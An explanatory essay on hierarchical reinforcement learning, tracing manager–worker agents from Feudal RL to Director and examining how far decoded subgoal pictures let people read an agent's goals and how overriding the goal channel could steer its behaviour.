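# Reading and overriding the goals a manager policy gives its worker

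## Managers, workers and goals as inputs

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training agents that make decisions on more than one timescale. In a two-level agent, a manager network picks a target, called a subgoal, every few steps, and a worker network picks the physical actions meant to reach it. Because the manager passes the subgoal to the worker as an explicit quantity, people could read it to learn what the agent is trying to do, or replace it with a target of their own.

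In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) suggest that hierarchy could give people an interpretable interface for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They argue that the forces at a robot's joints mean little to an onlooker, but a person can follow and correct a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced Director, an agent whose subgoals people can view as pictures. They suggest, more cautiously, that the pictures may help people audit failures afterwards, and may support interventions in some situations if someone can monitor them. They did not test an intervention.

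### A four-legged robot in a maze

A common test for these agents is a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that has to find its way through a maze. In Hafner and colleagues' version, the robot senses the state of its own body and has a camera that produces 64 by 64 pixel colour images. The agent sets the torque at each joint 50 times a second, and an attempt lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute. The walls have different colours so that the robot can work out where it is. The agent scores only on steps when the robot touches an object at one fixed place.

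A policy is the rule that turns the current situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Reward is the number that comes back from the environment after each step; here it is zero unless the robot is touching the object. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is 0.99 in Director. At that value, a reward ten seconds (500 steps) away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value. A policy that works purely step by step gets a very weak signal from the far end of the maze, and random leg movements will rarely get the robot there. A manager that decides once every eight steps, as Director's does, covers the same ten seconds in about 60 decisions.

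The worker is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as an input alongside the current situation. Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, write it as a map π: S × G → A, from a state and a goal to an action. The reward also depends on the goal. It is 1 if the next state matches the goal and 0 if it does not. At the same junction, the ant would turn left with one goal and right with another, without retraining. The goal channel is the input through which the worker receives its subgoal.

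The same paper shows the division of labour with a toy case in which an agent has to cross a row of five squares. Without levels, the agent must learn four separate moves to the right. With two levels, the manager learns to set square 3 and then square 5 as goals, and the worker learns to reach each goal in two moves.

In a row of squares, a goal is the number of a square. The ant with a camera has no such label, because each image consists of 12,288 numbers, and a small turn of the body changes many of them. A world model helps by compressing what the robot has observed into a latent state, a vector of numbers (1,024 in Director). This network also predicts how the vector will change as the robot acts. A decoder converts a latent state into an image, so if the manager picks a latent state as its subgoal, the decoder can draw that subgoal for people to look at. The resulting image, called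 a decoded goal, might show the purple wall in the middle of the maze.

### Rewarding obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) described the rule that makes the goal channel interesting, thirty years before Director. Its learning system is modelled on a feudal estate, with a chain of managers in which each sets tasks for the one below and only the lowest acts in the world. The central principle, reward hiding, is that a manager must reward its sub-manager for doing its bidding "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". A sub-manager that hits its assigned target is therefore rewarded even if the manager was wrong to set it, and one that misses earns nothing even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal.

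A companion principle, information hiding, limits each level to information about its own work. The sub-manager receives its task but not the task from which its manager derived it.

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a grid maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter into quarters, and so on, and assigned a manager to each region. A command was either a compass direction, meaning "move to the neighbouring region", or an instruction to search for the goal inside the current region. At first the feudal system learned more slowly than an ordinary learner, because many early moves were wasted when they failed to carry out any command. It later overtook the ordinary learner, and a similar pattern appeared after they moved the goal. They warned that they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the results are weak evidence about learning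 speed.

Dayan and Hinton observed that the ordinary learner knew how to reach one target, while the feudal system could efficiently carry out arbitrary large moves, including moves between regions that were irrelevant to the current goal. Learning these extra moves takes longer, because each sub-manager must learn to satisfy every task its manager sets, whether or not the task is useful. Dayan and Hinton therefore thought the scheme better suited to environments in which the set tasks can change.

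Such a worker looks like something a person could steer. Suppose the ant's manager asks for the purple wall because it is on the way to the reward object. Under reward hiding, the worker's reward depends only on reaching the purple wall, not on the manager's reason for choosing it. The same vector in the goal channel produces the same behaviour whoever put it there. So a person who would rather have the ant at the brown wall should be able to write "brown wall" into the channel and leave the worker to control the legs. This substitution is an override. An ordinary single-level policy has no comparable place to intervene, because its target is implicit in all of its weights, and changing the target generally means changing the reward and retraining.

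Dayan and Hinton's account of commands reveals a weakness in the argument. Sub-managers need not understand a command at first. After training, the command's meaning consists of how it influences the sub-manager's choices. This causes no trouble in the grid maze, because the designers decided in advance when "north" counted as done. If the agent invents its own commands, nobody has defined what they mean.

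### Three forerunners of Director

Later systems kept the manager and the worker but differed over what a subgoal is and what the worker earns reward for. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) made the subgoal a direction in a learned latent space. The worker earns reward when the latent state moves in that direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two. They trained the manager separately from the worker's learning signal, arguing that the goals would lose any semantic meaning and become internal variables if everything were trained as one network. But they also relaxed reward hiding. Their worker maximises a weighted sum, R + αR′, where R is the return from the task itself and R′ is the return from following subgoals. A version whose worker learned from subgoals alone performed worse than the full system,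 though better than the other variants they tried. The mixed reward makes it harder for a person to override the manager, because the person's subgoal has to compete with whatever the worker has learned about the task.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also ran an early, informal override. They recorded the goals that the manager issued during Seaquest, a submarine game, then fed one of them to the worker for a whole episode and plotted where the submarine went. Different goals kept it in different parts of the screen, and one sent it up for air, so the goal channel plainly affects this agent's behaviour. But they learned what each goal did by watching the submarine, and they picked the goals from the manager's own output, so the exercise provides little evidence about goals that a person composes.

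HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, drops the learned space altogether. Its subgoal is a desired change in the raw observation: so far along x, so far along y, limbs at such and such angles. The worker's reward is the negative distance between the pose requested and the pose reached,

r = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

where s is the observation and g the subgoal. Anyone can read a subgoal of this kind, and one can draw it as a ghostly robot standing where the real one should go. HIRO reached the end of its ant maze in 99% of trials, while a variant with subgoals in a learned space never did. It had help, though. The agent received its own coordinates and those of the target, and during training it earned reward at every step according to its distance from randomly placed targets. Director's ant gets none of this.

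HIRO's designers also helped to make its subgoals about places by deciding which parts of the readable goal format mattered. They let the manager request shifts of up to 10 units in x and y but only 0.5 in height, so position dominated the worker's reward. When Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, rescaled that reward so that every dimension counted equally, the robot could reach only the nearest of three test positions.

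Two of HIRO's ablations, experiments that change one component at a time, are relevant to overriding the manager's goals. In one, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker on past experience relabelled with random goals. Learning sped up at first and then stalled, which they suggested might be because the worker now had to satisfy almost any goal instead of the ones its manager set. In the other, they trained the worker on random goals beforehand and then froze it, which hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks. Neither experiment involved a person's goals, but the results hint that a worker may perform best under its manager when it specializes in that manager's goals, while a person who wants to override the manager would prefer a worker that can follow a wider range of goals.

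*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents the third forerunner, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). HAC has up to three levels, and each level gives the one below it a state to reach. In the paper's illustration, an ant crosses several rooms while coloured boxes mark the final goal, an intermediate subgoal and a nearer one, so a viewer can see the whole plan. HAC also relies on human design, since people set by hand how close the robot must come to a subgoal for it to count as reached.

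HAC also shows how a manager can set goals its worker cannot reach. When Levy and colleagues removed subgoal testing, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in its allotted steps and had not been trained for. In subgoal testing, the lower levels act without exploratory noise some of the time (30% in their experiments), and the upper level receives a penalty if they miss the subgoal.

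Even with such penalties, hand-made goal spaces can be brittle. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) used HAC to control a simulated robot arm whose goals were x, y and z coordinates. When they appended a fourth number to the goals that was always zero, HAC had not converged after 100 epochs, although it had converged after 10 without the extra number. A single-level learner was unaffected, so they attributed the problem to the manager, which now had to find the small valid part of a larger space of subgoals.

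Director combines features that these systems had separately. Its subgoals are latent states, so nobody has to design a goal space or supply map coordinates. In its standard form, the worker earns reward only for reaching these subgoals, as Dayan and Hinton prescribed. Unlike the goals in HIRO and HAC, the subgoals are not legible on their own, so Director relies on a decoder to make them partly legible.

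### What the evidence has to settle

People might be able to read a manager's goals without being able to control the worker by overriding them, or the reverse. An agent might produce clear pictures of subgoals that have little influence on how it moves. A worker might also follow goal vectors exactly even though people can't interpret them.

A person can read a subgoal given as x and y coordinates almost automatically. If the subgoal is 1,024 unlabelled numbers, whether a person can read it depends on what the decoder draws and whether people interpret the drawing correctly. A demanding test would have people predict the robot's next moves from the decoded goal before the robot makes them, since a picture can easily seem meaningful to someone who has already seen what happened next.

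The subgoal a manager gives its worker does not state the manager's objective, meaning whatever training rewarded the manager for. If an ant heads for the purple wall, its manager may have learned to reach the reward object behind the wall or to visit unfamiliar places. The subgoal may also have little effect on the worker, which receives the current state too and might behave sensibly from that alone. Finding out how much the subgoal contributes requires altering it and measuring what changes.

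Reward hiding makes the source of a command irrelevant to the worker, but the worker may still fail to reach a subgoal that a person writes. It learned to obey on the range of targets it met during training, and a person's target may lie outside that range or be physically out of reach. The person also has to express a target such as "go to the brown wall" in the format the worker accepts, which is a few coordinates in HIRO and a point in the latent space in Director.

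## How Director makes a goal that can be turned into a picture

Director's manager picks a short code based on the current latent state. Another network expands the code into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which is the subgoal. The worker then chooses the robot's joint torques based on the current latent state and the subgoal. The world model's decoder can turn the subgoal into a picture for people to look at, but the worker never receives the picture.

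### The world model and its decoder

Director borrows its world model from PlaNet, a 2018 agent that planned from camera images. The model consists of four networks, which Hafner and colleagues train together:

- Representation model: repr(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, x_t)
- Dynamics model: dyn(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Decoder: rec(s_t) ≈ x_t
- Reward predictor: rew(s_{t+1}) ≈ r_t

Here x_t is the observation at step t, a_t the action, r_t the task reward and s_t the latent state. The vertical bar means "given". The representation model combines the new observation with the previous latent state and action, so s_t can retain things the camera no longer shows, such as a wall the ant has just passed. The dynamics model estimates the same latent state without the observation. Applying it repeatedly produces an imagined trajectory, and Director trains its policies on these trajectories.

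Training uses sequences from a replay buffer, the agent's store of past experience. It minimises the sum over time steps of

β KL[repr ‖ dyn] + ‖rec(s_t) − x_t‖² + (rew(s_{t+1}) − r_t)²

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first term is small when the dynamics model accurately predicts the latent state. The second is the error in the reconstructed observation, and the third is the error in the predicted reward. The constant β sets the weight of predictability relative to reconstruction quality.

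Director has a decoder because redrawing the observation gives the world model a rich training signal. Neither policy needs the decoder, since both learn and act on latent states. Making the subgoals readable therefore takes almost no extra work. Hafner and colleagues added the hierarchy to DreamerV2, a single-level agent with a similar world model, in only about 250 lines of code, and it increased computing time by 20%.

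A picture can leave out part of what a latent state contains. Hafner and colleagues point out that a latent goal can include velocity, which a still image can't show. The third term in the loss also trains s_t to carry information about task reward, whether or not that information is visible in the scene. Two subgoals could therefore produce nearly the same picture and still differ in ways that affect the worker's actions.

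### Sixteen million possible goals

The manager could in principle output all 1,024 numbers itself. Hafner and colleagues tried that as an ablation, and it failed in environments with sparser rewards, probably because choosing so many continuous values at once is too hard a control problem. The standard agent instead has a goal autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress latent states into short codes and expand the codes again:

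- Goal encoder: enc(z | s_t)
- Goal decoder: dec(z) ≈ s_t

This goal decoder turns a code into a latent state, and the world model's separate image decoder turns a latent state into a picture.

The encoder outputs a table of scores with eight rows and eight columns. Each row is a categorical variable, a choice among eight classes, and the encoder samples one class per row. The eight sampled classes form a code, such as 3-1-8-2-2-7-5-4. Director gives the code to its networks as 64 numbers, eight of which are 1 and the rest 0. There are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible codes, so each one carries 24 bits.

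A single long list of goals would need roughly one entry for every distinct state in the environment, and the manager could not generalise from one entry to another. Because each code consists of eight separate choices, two codes can share seven of them, and what the manager learns about one code can carry over to the other. Nobody assigned meanings to the eight positions, and nothing in training makes a particular position stand for wall colour or the angle of a leg.

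The autoencoder learns by minimising

‖dec(z) − s_t‖² + β KL[enc(z | s_t) ‖ p(z)]

where z is a code sampled from the encoder, p(z) is the uniform distribution over codes, and this β is 1. The first term rewards codes from which the goal decoder can rebuild the latent state. The second encourages the encoder to use all the available codes instead of a favourite few. Sampling a class is an abrupt step through which gradients cannot pass, so Director uses a standard workaround, straight-through estimation, which treats the sampled class as if it were the underlying probabilities when it computes the update. The autoencoder's errors do not alter the world model.

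The autoencoder trains on latent states from the replay buffer, so the goals it can express depend on where the agent has been. In the notes to their source code, Hafner and colleagues say that the autoencoder supports the manager "in choosing realistic goals". A realistic goal may still be out of reach, because the goal decoder receives only the code the manager chooses and no information about where the robot is. The manager can therefore give an ant at the start of the maze a subgoal from the far end.

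Some of the 16.8 million codes may also not expand into states that could occur, because training tests the goal decoder only on codes that the encoder has produced from real experience. The picture of a subgoal, rec(dec(z)), depends on both the goal decoder and the image decoder, and each is an approximation. The image decoder learned from latent states that the representation model produced, not from the goal decoder's output. If the picture looks blurred or strange, a person can't tell from it whether the subgoal itself is odd or the image decoder rendered it badly.

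### What the manager earns reward for

Every K = 8 steps, the manager takes the current latent state and outputs eight probability distributions, one for each position in the code:

mgr(z | s_t)

Director samples a code z and expands it into the subgoal, g = dec(z). The manager issues a new subgoal every eight steps, whether or not the worker has reached the previous one. For the ant, which acts 50 times a second, this is every 0.16 seconds. The subgoal can be much more than eight steps away. Hafner and colleagues report that the manager often learns to pick the most distant goals that the worker can achieve.

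The manager's objective combines task reward, with a weight of 1.0, and a novelty bonus, with a weight of 0.1. The bonus is the autoencoder's error on the state the agent arrives in:

r_expl = ‖dec(z) − s_{t+1}‖², where z is sampled from enc(z | s_{t+1})

The autoencoder rebuilds familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error is a sign of novelty. Hafner and colleagues added the bonus because a worker that learns only to reach goals could otherwise drift back to the common states it has trained on most. They divide the task return and the novelty return by their running standard deviations before applying the weights, so 1.0 and 0.1 apply to quantities on a similar scale. In the maze, the ant receives no task reward until it first touches the object, so until then the bonus is the main thing that makes one subgoal better than another for the manager.

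Both rewards depend on the states that follow, and neither formula contains the subgoal g, so the subgoal affects the manager's reward only through what the worker does with it. Suppose one vector decodes into a clear picture of the purple wall and another decodes into a smear, but both send the ant down the same corridor in the same way. The manager earns the same reward for either, so training does not favor the one that people can understand.

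Hafner and colleagues list as a related limitation that the manager treats its choices as a black box, with no information that its codes correspond to states. It learns which codes lead to high returns much as a single-level agent learns which actions to take. The design does not require subgoals to look like sensible destinations. If they do, it is because such destinations happen to work well with this worker.

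### Learning inside imagined trajectories

While acting, Director updates the world model every 16 steps on a batch of stored sequences, then updates the autoencoder on the resulting latent states. Starting from those states, it imagines trajectories 16 steps long. In them, the current manager chooses goals, the current worker chooses actions, and the dynamics model predicts the states that follow. The reward predictor estimates the task reward. Both policies are trained on the same imagined trajectories.

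For the manager, Director keeps every eighth state and adds up the rewards in between, so a 16-step trajectory contains two decisions. For the worker, it cuts the trajectory into two eight-step pieces, each with a single subgoal.

Both policies use an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic is a network v that estimates the return still to come. Working backwards from the end of the trajectory at step H, Director computes a target for each step:

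V_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v(s_{t+1}) + λV_{t+1}], with V_H = v(s_H)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target relies on the critic's estimate one step ahead versus the rewards later in the imagined trajectory. The critic learns to predict V_t, and the actor learns to make a choice more probable when V_t is higher than the critic estimated. Another term keeps the actor from settling on one choice too early. The manager has separate critics for task reward and novelty.

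The worker's critic takes the subgoal as an input. At the end of an eight-step piece, it estimates how much reward would follow if the subgoal stayed the same. The worker can therefore learn to approach subgoals that take more than eight steps to reach, even though it never trains on one for more than eight steps at a time.

Under this arrangement, the worker trains on the subgoals that the manager currently picks in the imagined trajectories. Director has no separate phase in which the worker practises on random codes or on a list of places that people care about. A person could therefore choose a valid code that is unlike any the worker has had to pursue.

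The manager, worker and autoencoder all change together, so the meaning of a code can also change during training. A code that expands into a view of the brown wall at one point might expand into something else after further updates. Hafner and colleagues partly shield the worker from this by giving it the expanded vector g instead of the code z, which makes its learning approximately independent of the autoencoder's. After training, each code always expands into the same vector.

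### What the worker earns reward for

The worker is a policy over physical actions:

wkr(a_t | s_t, g)

In the standard version of Director, its only reward is a measure of similarity between the subgoal and the latent state it reaches:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)

Here s is the next latent state, the dot means multiplying matching components and adding up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of the vector g. Hafner and colleagues call this the max-cosine reward. Two dimensions are enough to see how it behaves:

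| Subgoal g | State s | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 5 | 0.5 |
| (3, 4) | (6, 8) | 10 | 0.5 |
| (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 5 | 0.8 |
| (0, 5) | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 |

A state that exactly matches the subgoal (3, 4) earns a reward of 1. The states (1.5, 2) and (6, 8) point in the same direction but are half and twice as long, so each earns 0.5. Ordinary cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, would give all three states 1. Hafner and colleagues rejected cosine similarity because it would encourage the worker to stay near the origin of the latent space, where a small movement in the right direction is enough to match any goal.

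With the subgoal (0, 5), by contrast, the states (0, 4) and (3, 4) both earn 0.8, because the 3 is multiplied by the subgoal's zero and drops out of the sum. The reward therefore may not enforce a component that the manager sets to zero. Under a reward equal to negative distance, like HIRO's, the same two states would score −1 and about −3.2, so the worker would have to take the first component into account as well.

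This freedom seems to help the agent. When Hafner and colleagues compared several rewards, the three based on multiplying vectors in this way performed well, and negative distance did substantially worse. They suggest this is because a subgoal can switch off some dimensions by setting them to zero. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but does not rule out others, because the rewards also differ in other ways. For example, the scale of a distance reward, unlike that of the max-cosine reward, depends on the scale of the latent space.

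The same freedom makes the pictures harder to interpret. The image decoder draws a whole scene from all 1,024 numbers, and a zero in the latent vector does not necessarily appear as a blank patch. The picture therefore does not show which parts of the scene the worker is rewarded for matching.

The freedom does have limits. As long as the state is no longer than the subgoal, the formula reduces to

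r = (g · s)/‖g‖²

and only the part of s that lies along g counts. Once the state is longer than the subgoal, m grows and the reward falls. With g = (0, 5), the state (12, 5) earns only about 0.15. A state with a 3 in the first position can never earn more than 0.8, whatever its second component. To earn the full reward of 1, the state has to equal the subgoal in every component, including the zeros.

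Partial matches are ambiguous even when the subgoal has no zeros. With g = (3, 4), the states (2.4, 3.2) and (0, 5) both earn a reward of 0.8, although the first has the right proportions but is too short and the second has the right length but lacks the first component. With 1,024 components, there are far more ways to match a subgoal partly, and the worker will often do so because the manager can choose distant subgoals and replaces them every eight steps. A picture of the subgoal shows the state that would earn full reward, but the ant can earn most of that reward in states that look different.

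In a 2022 post on Google's research blog, Hafner and colleagues write that the worker "has no knowledge of the task". That is true of its reward, but some information about the task can still reach the worker through s and g, because the latent states it learns to match come from a world model that has learned to predict task reward. Using that information earns the worker reward only when it brings the worker closer to the subgoal. In a second version of Director, the worker also earns task reward, as Vezhnevets and colleagues' worker did.

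### Where people can read and where they can write

A person can read a new subgoal before the worker takes its first step towards it by running g through the image decoder and looking at rec(g). The code z can't be read on its own, since 3-1-8-2-2-7-5-4 means nothing until the goal decoder has expanded it. The picture is not fed to the worker, so painting the purple wall brown in it would not change the ant's behaviour.

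To change the behaviour, a person has to replace either z or g. If they replace z, they supply eight choices and the goal decoder expands them as usual, so the worker receives the kind of vector that the manager could have sent. Replacing g gives more freedom because it can be any 1,024 numbers, but most of those vectors match no state that the ant could be in. The manager issues a new subgoal every eight steps, so the person has to keep overriding it for as long as they want the ant to follow their goal.

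Neither input accepts a picture. The image decoder only converts latent states to images. The representation model converts images to latent states, but it also needs the previous latent state and action, so a photograph of the brown wall does not determine the whole vector. Any agent that takes goals as images has this difficulty. Director's networks would permit a slower method, in which a person decodes many codes into pictures and picks a code whose picture looks like the brown wall. The person would still not know the velocity in the resulting subgoal, or which of its components are zero.

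In keeping with reward hiding, the worker's reward formula does not depend on the source of g. The formula also creates a strong incentive for the worker to learn to use g, because the same state earns a high reward under one subgoal and a low one under another. How well the worker learns to use g, and for which subgoals, depends on training.

### Nothing checks that a goal is within reach

Hafner and colleagues argue in the blog post that because all the components train at the same time, the manager learns to select goals that the worker can achieve. Director encourages this only indirectly, because the manager's reward has no term for whether the worker reaches the goal. HAC, by contrast, penalises its upper levels for some of the subgoals that the level below misses. If a Director manager's subgoals leave the worker moving ineffectively, the manager will usually earn little task reward,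 so it will tend to stop choosing them. But an unreachable subgoal can still be good for the manager if pursuing it moves the ant in the right direction.

Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, treat this as a flaw. They kept most of Director's architecture but replaced the goal autoencoder with networks that predict where the robot could get from its current position in a set number of steps. Their manager chooses among predictions 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead, plus an unrestricted option like Director's. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, their agent scored 866 and Director 435. On a similar task with a four-legged robot, the scores were 925 and 719. Their agent also scored higher in two ant mazes, but by less than the typical variation between runs.

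Ablations by Sharma and colleagues suggest that unreachable goals alone don't explain Director's lower scores. They also trained agents with a single fixed horizon of 16, 32 or 64 steps, whose subgoals come from predictions of where the robot could be after that time. These agents did not reliably beat Director. They scored between 329 and 511 on the cheetah task, and all three scored slightly or well below Director's 380 on a hopping task. The large gains appeared only when the manager could switch between horizons. The comparison is rough, with three runs per agent, but it suggests that choosing the right distance mattered more than ruling out remote goals.

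The redesign also changes what a code written by a person would mean. In Director, a code expands into the same latent state wherever the robot is. In the fixed-horizon parts of the newer agent, the expansion depends on the current state, so a code describes a change from that state, and the same code sent at two junctions could specify two different places. This may make it easier to keep goals within the worker's abilities, but a person could no longer keep a list of codes with fixed destinations.

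*DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) describes a planning agent that keeps Director's similarity measure but also tests whether a subgoal is reachable before using it. The agent imagines the worker pursuing the subgoal for a fixed number of steps, then compares the final state with the subgoal. If the similarity is above a threshold, the subgoal counts as reachable, and the manager earns reward for plans made up of reachable subgoals. In a maze of 25 rooms, the agent reached its destination in 99% of attempts, against 82% for the best earlier method tested. The comparison did not include Director, so the result does not show how much the test would improve it.

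The same kind of test could warn a person that the worker is unlikely to reach the subgoal they have written. It would be only as good as the world model's predictions, and it would share the max-cosine reward's ambiguity. With a threshold below 0.8, the states (0, 4) and (3, 4) would both count as reaching the subgoal (0, 5). A person who cared about the first component would also have to look at the imagined final state, which the image decoder can draw just as it draws a subgoal.

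## What people see in the decoded goals

Hafner and colleagues ran trained Director agents and, for eight environments, show the decoded goals beside the images the agents received at the same moments. Some decoded goals show a place, some show a body posture, and others mainly show a sign of success, such as a higher score. A viewer can learn a good deal about where the agent will go next from a goal that shows a place, but almost nothing about what it will do from one that mainly shows a score.

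### Places

In the medium-sized ant maze, the decoded goals first show the purple wall in the middle. Once the ant reaches it, they show the reward object and then the brown wall behind it. Someone with a plan of the maze and its wall colours could work out from these pictures where the ant is heading. The ant earns no task reward for reaching the brown wall, but heading for it makes the ant step onto the reward object.

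Hafner and colleagues observed that the manager chose fewer intermediate subgoals as training went on, because the worker had learned to reach more distant goals. The decoded goals would therefore show fewer waypoints along the route for a well-trained ant than for one early in training.

In one task from DMLab, a collection of first-person 3D tasks, the agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The decoded goals show good objects such as balloons. The worker reached the balloons regardless of the wall textures, which Hafner and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to focus on the achievable parts of a goal. That helps the agent, but a viewer who took a decoded goal literally might expect the agent to look for a balloon in front of one particular wall.

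Crafter is a 2D survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and copes with monsters at night. In the episode that Hafner and colleagues describe, one decoded goal shows a cave, which they interpret as a suggestion to look for stone. As night falls, the goals show a small cave or an island, which they interpret as a place to hide from the monsters. Both readings make sense in context, but they depend largely on that context, because a picture of a cave doesn't show whether the agent is going there for stone or for shelter.

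### Postures

Walker is a simulated robot that has to learn to walk. Its decoded goals show the body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. The floor pattern shifts from one goal to the next, so a viewer can infer that the robot should be travelling. The worker has to learn for itself how to stand up and move the legs. Decoded goals for a four-legged robot look similar.

For a simulated humanoid, the goals show an extended pose with open arms, and the worker responds with energetic forward jumps. The pose fits the jumps in hindsight, but someone who saw only the pose might well not have predicted jumping.

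Part of the explanation may be velocity, which a still image can't show. A frame of a leaning robot with both feet in the air could show a robot that is running or one that is falling over. Hafner and colleagues think the latent goals for Walker probably also specify a high forward velocity, but they did not measure this. In *H-JEPA* (2026), a project on hierarchical world models, researchers froze the trained model and trained small networks, called probes, to recover known quantities from its latent vectors. In a block-pushing task, one of these quantities was the agent's velocity. A similar probe could show whether Director's goals for Walker specify a speed, and how high it is.

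### Scores, inventories and animations

In the video game Pong, the decoded goals show a higher number on the score display at the top of the screen. The worker pursues this goal by outplaying its opponent, but the picture doesn't show how. A viewer therefore learns only that the agent is trying to score, which anyone who knows Pong would assume. According to Hafner and colleagues, the manager often leaves the method to the worker in this way when a task is easy for the worker to learn.

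Another DMLab task produces a similar result. When the agent collects the reward object, the environment plays a short animation and moves the agent to a random spot in the maze. The decoded goals show this animation, so someone who knows the game can tell that the agent is trying to collect the object, but not where the object is or which way the agent will turn.

Decoded goals are more informative when the environment's display records intermediate steps. In Crafter, they show wooden tools and higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory at the bottom of the screen. The worker then collects wood and makes a pickaxe and a sword. The pictures show what the worker will try to obtain, but not which tree it will use. In Visual Pin Pad, the agent has to step on coloured pads in the right order, and a strip at the bottom of the screen records the pads it has activated. Hafner and colleagues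 explain in their blog post that the manager sets subgoals partly through this strip and partly by highlighting pads. If the decoded strip has one more colour than the current one, a viewer could use it to predict the next pad.

In *Hieros*, Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich (2023) built a three-level agent based on Director's design and decoded its subgoals for one moment in each of three Atari games. In Frostbite, the subgoals show progress on an igloo that the player must build to reach the next level. In Freeway, they show the player crossing the road. In Breakout, where the player must hit a ball with a paddle, they show only a higher score and omit the ball.

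Mattes and colleagues do not explain why the ball is missing. HIEROS builds its subgoals from only one of the two parts of its latent state, while its image decoder uses both. The ball could therefore be missing from the subgoal itself, or the problem could lie in the world model or in how they produced the picture. The subgoals also explain less of the behaviour in HIEROS than in standard Director, because HIEROS's lower levels also earn task reward, which is weighted more than three times as heavily as the reward for reaching subgoals. A worker rewarded for breaking bricks has an incentive to hit the ball whatever its subgoal looks like.

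HIEROS outscored DreamerV3, a single-level agent, in the two games with informative goals, by 2,901 to 909 in Frostbite and 31 to 0 in Freeway. In Breakout it scored lower, with 10 against DreamerV3's 31. Perhaps the hierarchy helps most in games where it finds concrete subgoals, but three games are far too few to tell.

### A direction more often than a destination

Director's manager often replaces a goal before the worker has fully reached it, so the decoded picture indicates where the agent is heading more than where it will end up. This makes a viewer's interpretation hard to check, because the viewer may read a goal correctly and still never see the agent arrive in the scene it shows.

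*Dot-to-Dot* (Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) describes an earlier hierarchical system in which a simulated robot hand learned to turn a cube to a target orientation by way of an intermediate one. In one episode, the hand ran out of time before it reached the intermediate orientation. The subgoal was still useful because the hand had by then turned one face of the cube the right way, and it went on to reach the target.

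A sharp picture doesn't guarantee a good subgoal, either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines a two-level planner whose higher level predicts the latent states that the lower level should pass through. The researchers trained a decoder to draw these predicted states. The pictures preserved the scene's main geometry and the agent's position, but the planner often failed to control the agent. The researchers concluded that the failures probably came from poor planning, bad timing or the choice of subgoals, rather than from a complete loss of visual information.

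Blurred pictures are easier to interpret when someone has measured how accurately the decoder reproduces images. *LePlanner* (2026), which describes a controller that plans in latent space, reports such measurements. In a simple two-room environment, the decoder scored 0.9991 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, which the researchers considered high enough to treat its pictures as evidence about the world model. In a block-pushing task, the pictures were accurate enough to show where the block and the pusher were, but not accurate enough for the researchers to draw conclusions from blur. Hafner and colleagues report no comparable score for Director's decoded goals.

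There is some evidence that the image decoder alone doesn't account for Director's sensible pictures. In a version without the goal autoencoder, the same kind of decoder produced uninterpretable pictures. The decoder evidently can't turn every vector into a plausible scene, so a clear picture of the purple wall reflects something about the subgoal.

### Examples that the designers chose and explained

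Hafner and colleagues conclude that Director "chooses semantically meaningful goals" across domains, and their examples support a modest version of this claim. The agent found walls, tools and postures without anyone telling it that these were useful categories, using the same settings in every environment. In several cases, the worker's behaviour also matched the decoded goal, as when the ant went to the purple wall and the Crafter agent made the pickaxe.

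The evidence consists of episodes that Director's designers selected and interpreted. They tested Director on 55 Atari games, but the paper shows decoded goals for only one, Pong. It doesn't report how many goals were clear, ambiguous or meaningless. The designers also knew the task and could see what the agent did next when they interpreted its goals. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), an experiment in which people watched agents learn, warns that observers project task goals onto an agent, and that these may differ from its actual goals.

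Earlier systems presented as explainable hierarchies relied on similar evidence. Beyret and colleagues also trained a robot arm to push a cube across a table, with a green dot for the subgoal and a red dot for the final goal. They checked still frames to see whether the green dots were in sensible places, and found them roughly midway between the cube and its target. They also drew a heat map of the value that the higher level assigned to every possible subgoal on the table. The values were nearly equal after one round of training, but by the end the highest ones formed a distinct region between the start and the target. The map shows which alternatives the higher level rated almost as highly, whereas one of Director's decoded goals shows only the subgoal that the manager picked. Such a map is practical when the subgoals lie on a flat tabletop, but not for Director's 16.8 million codes.

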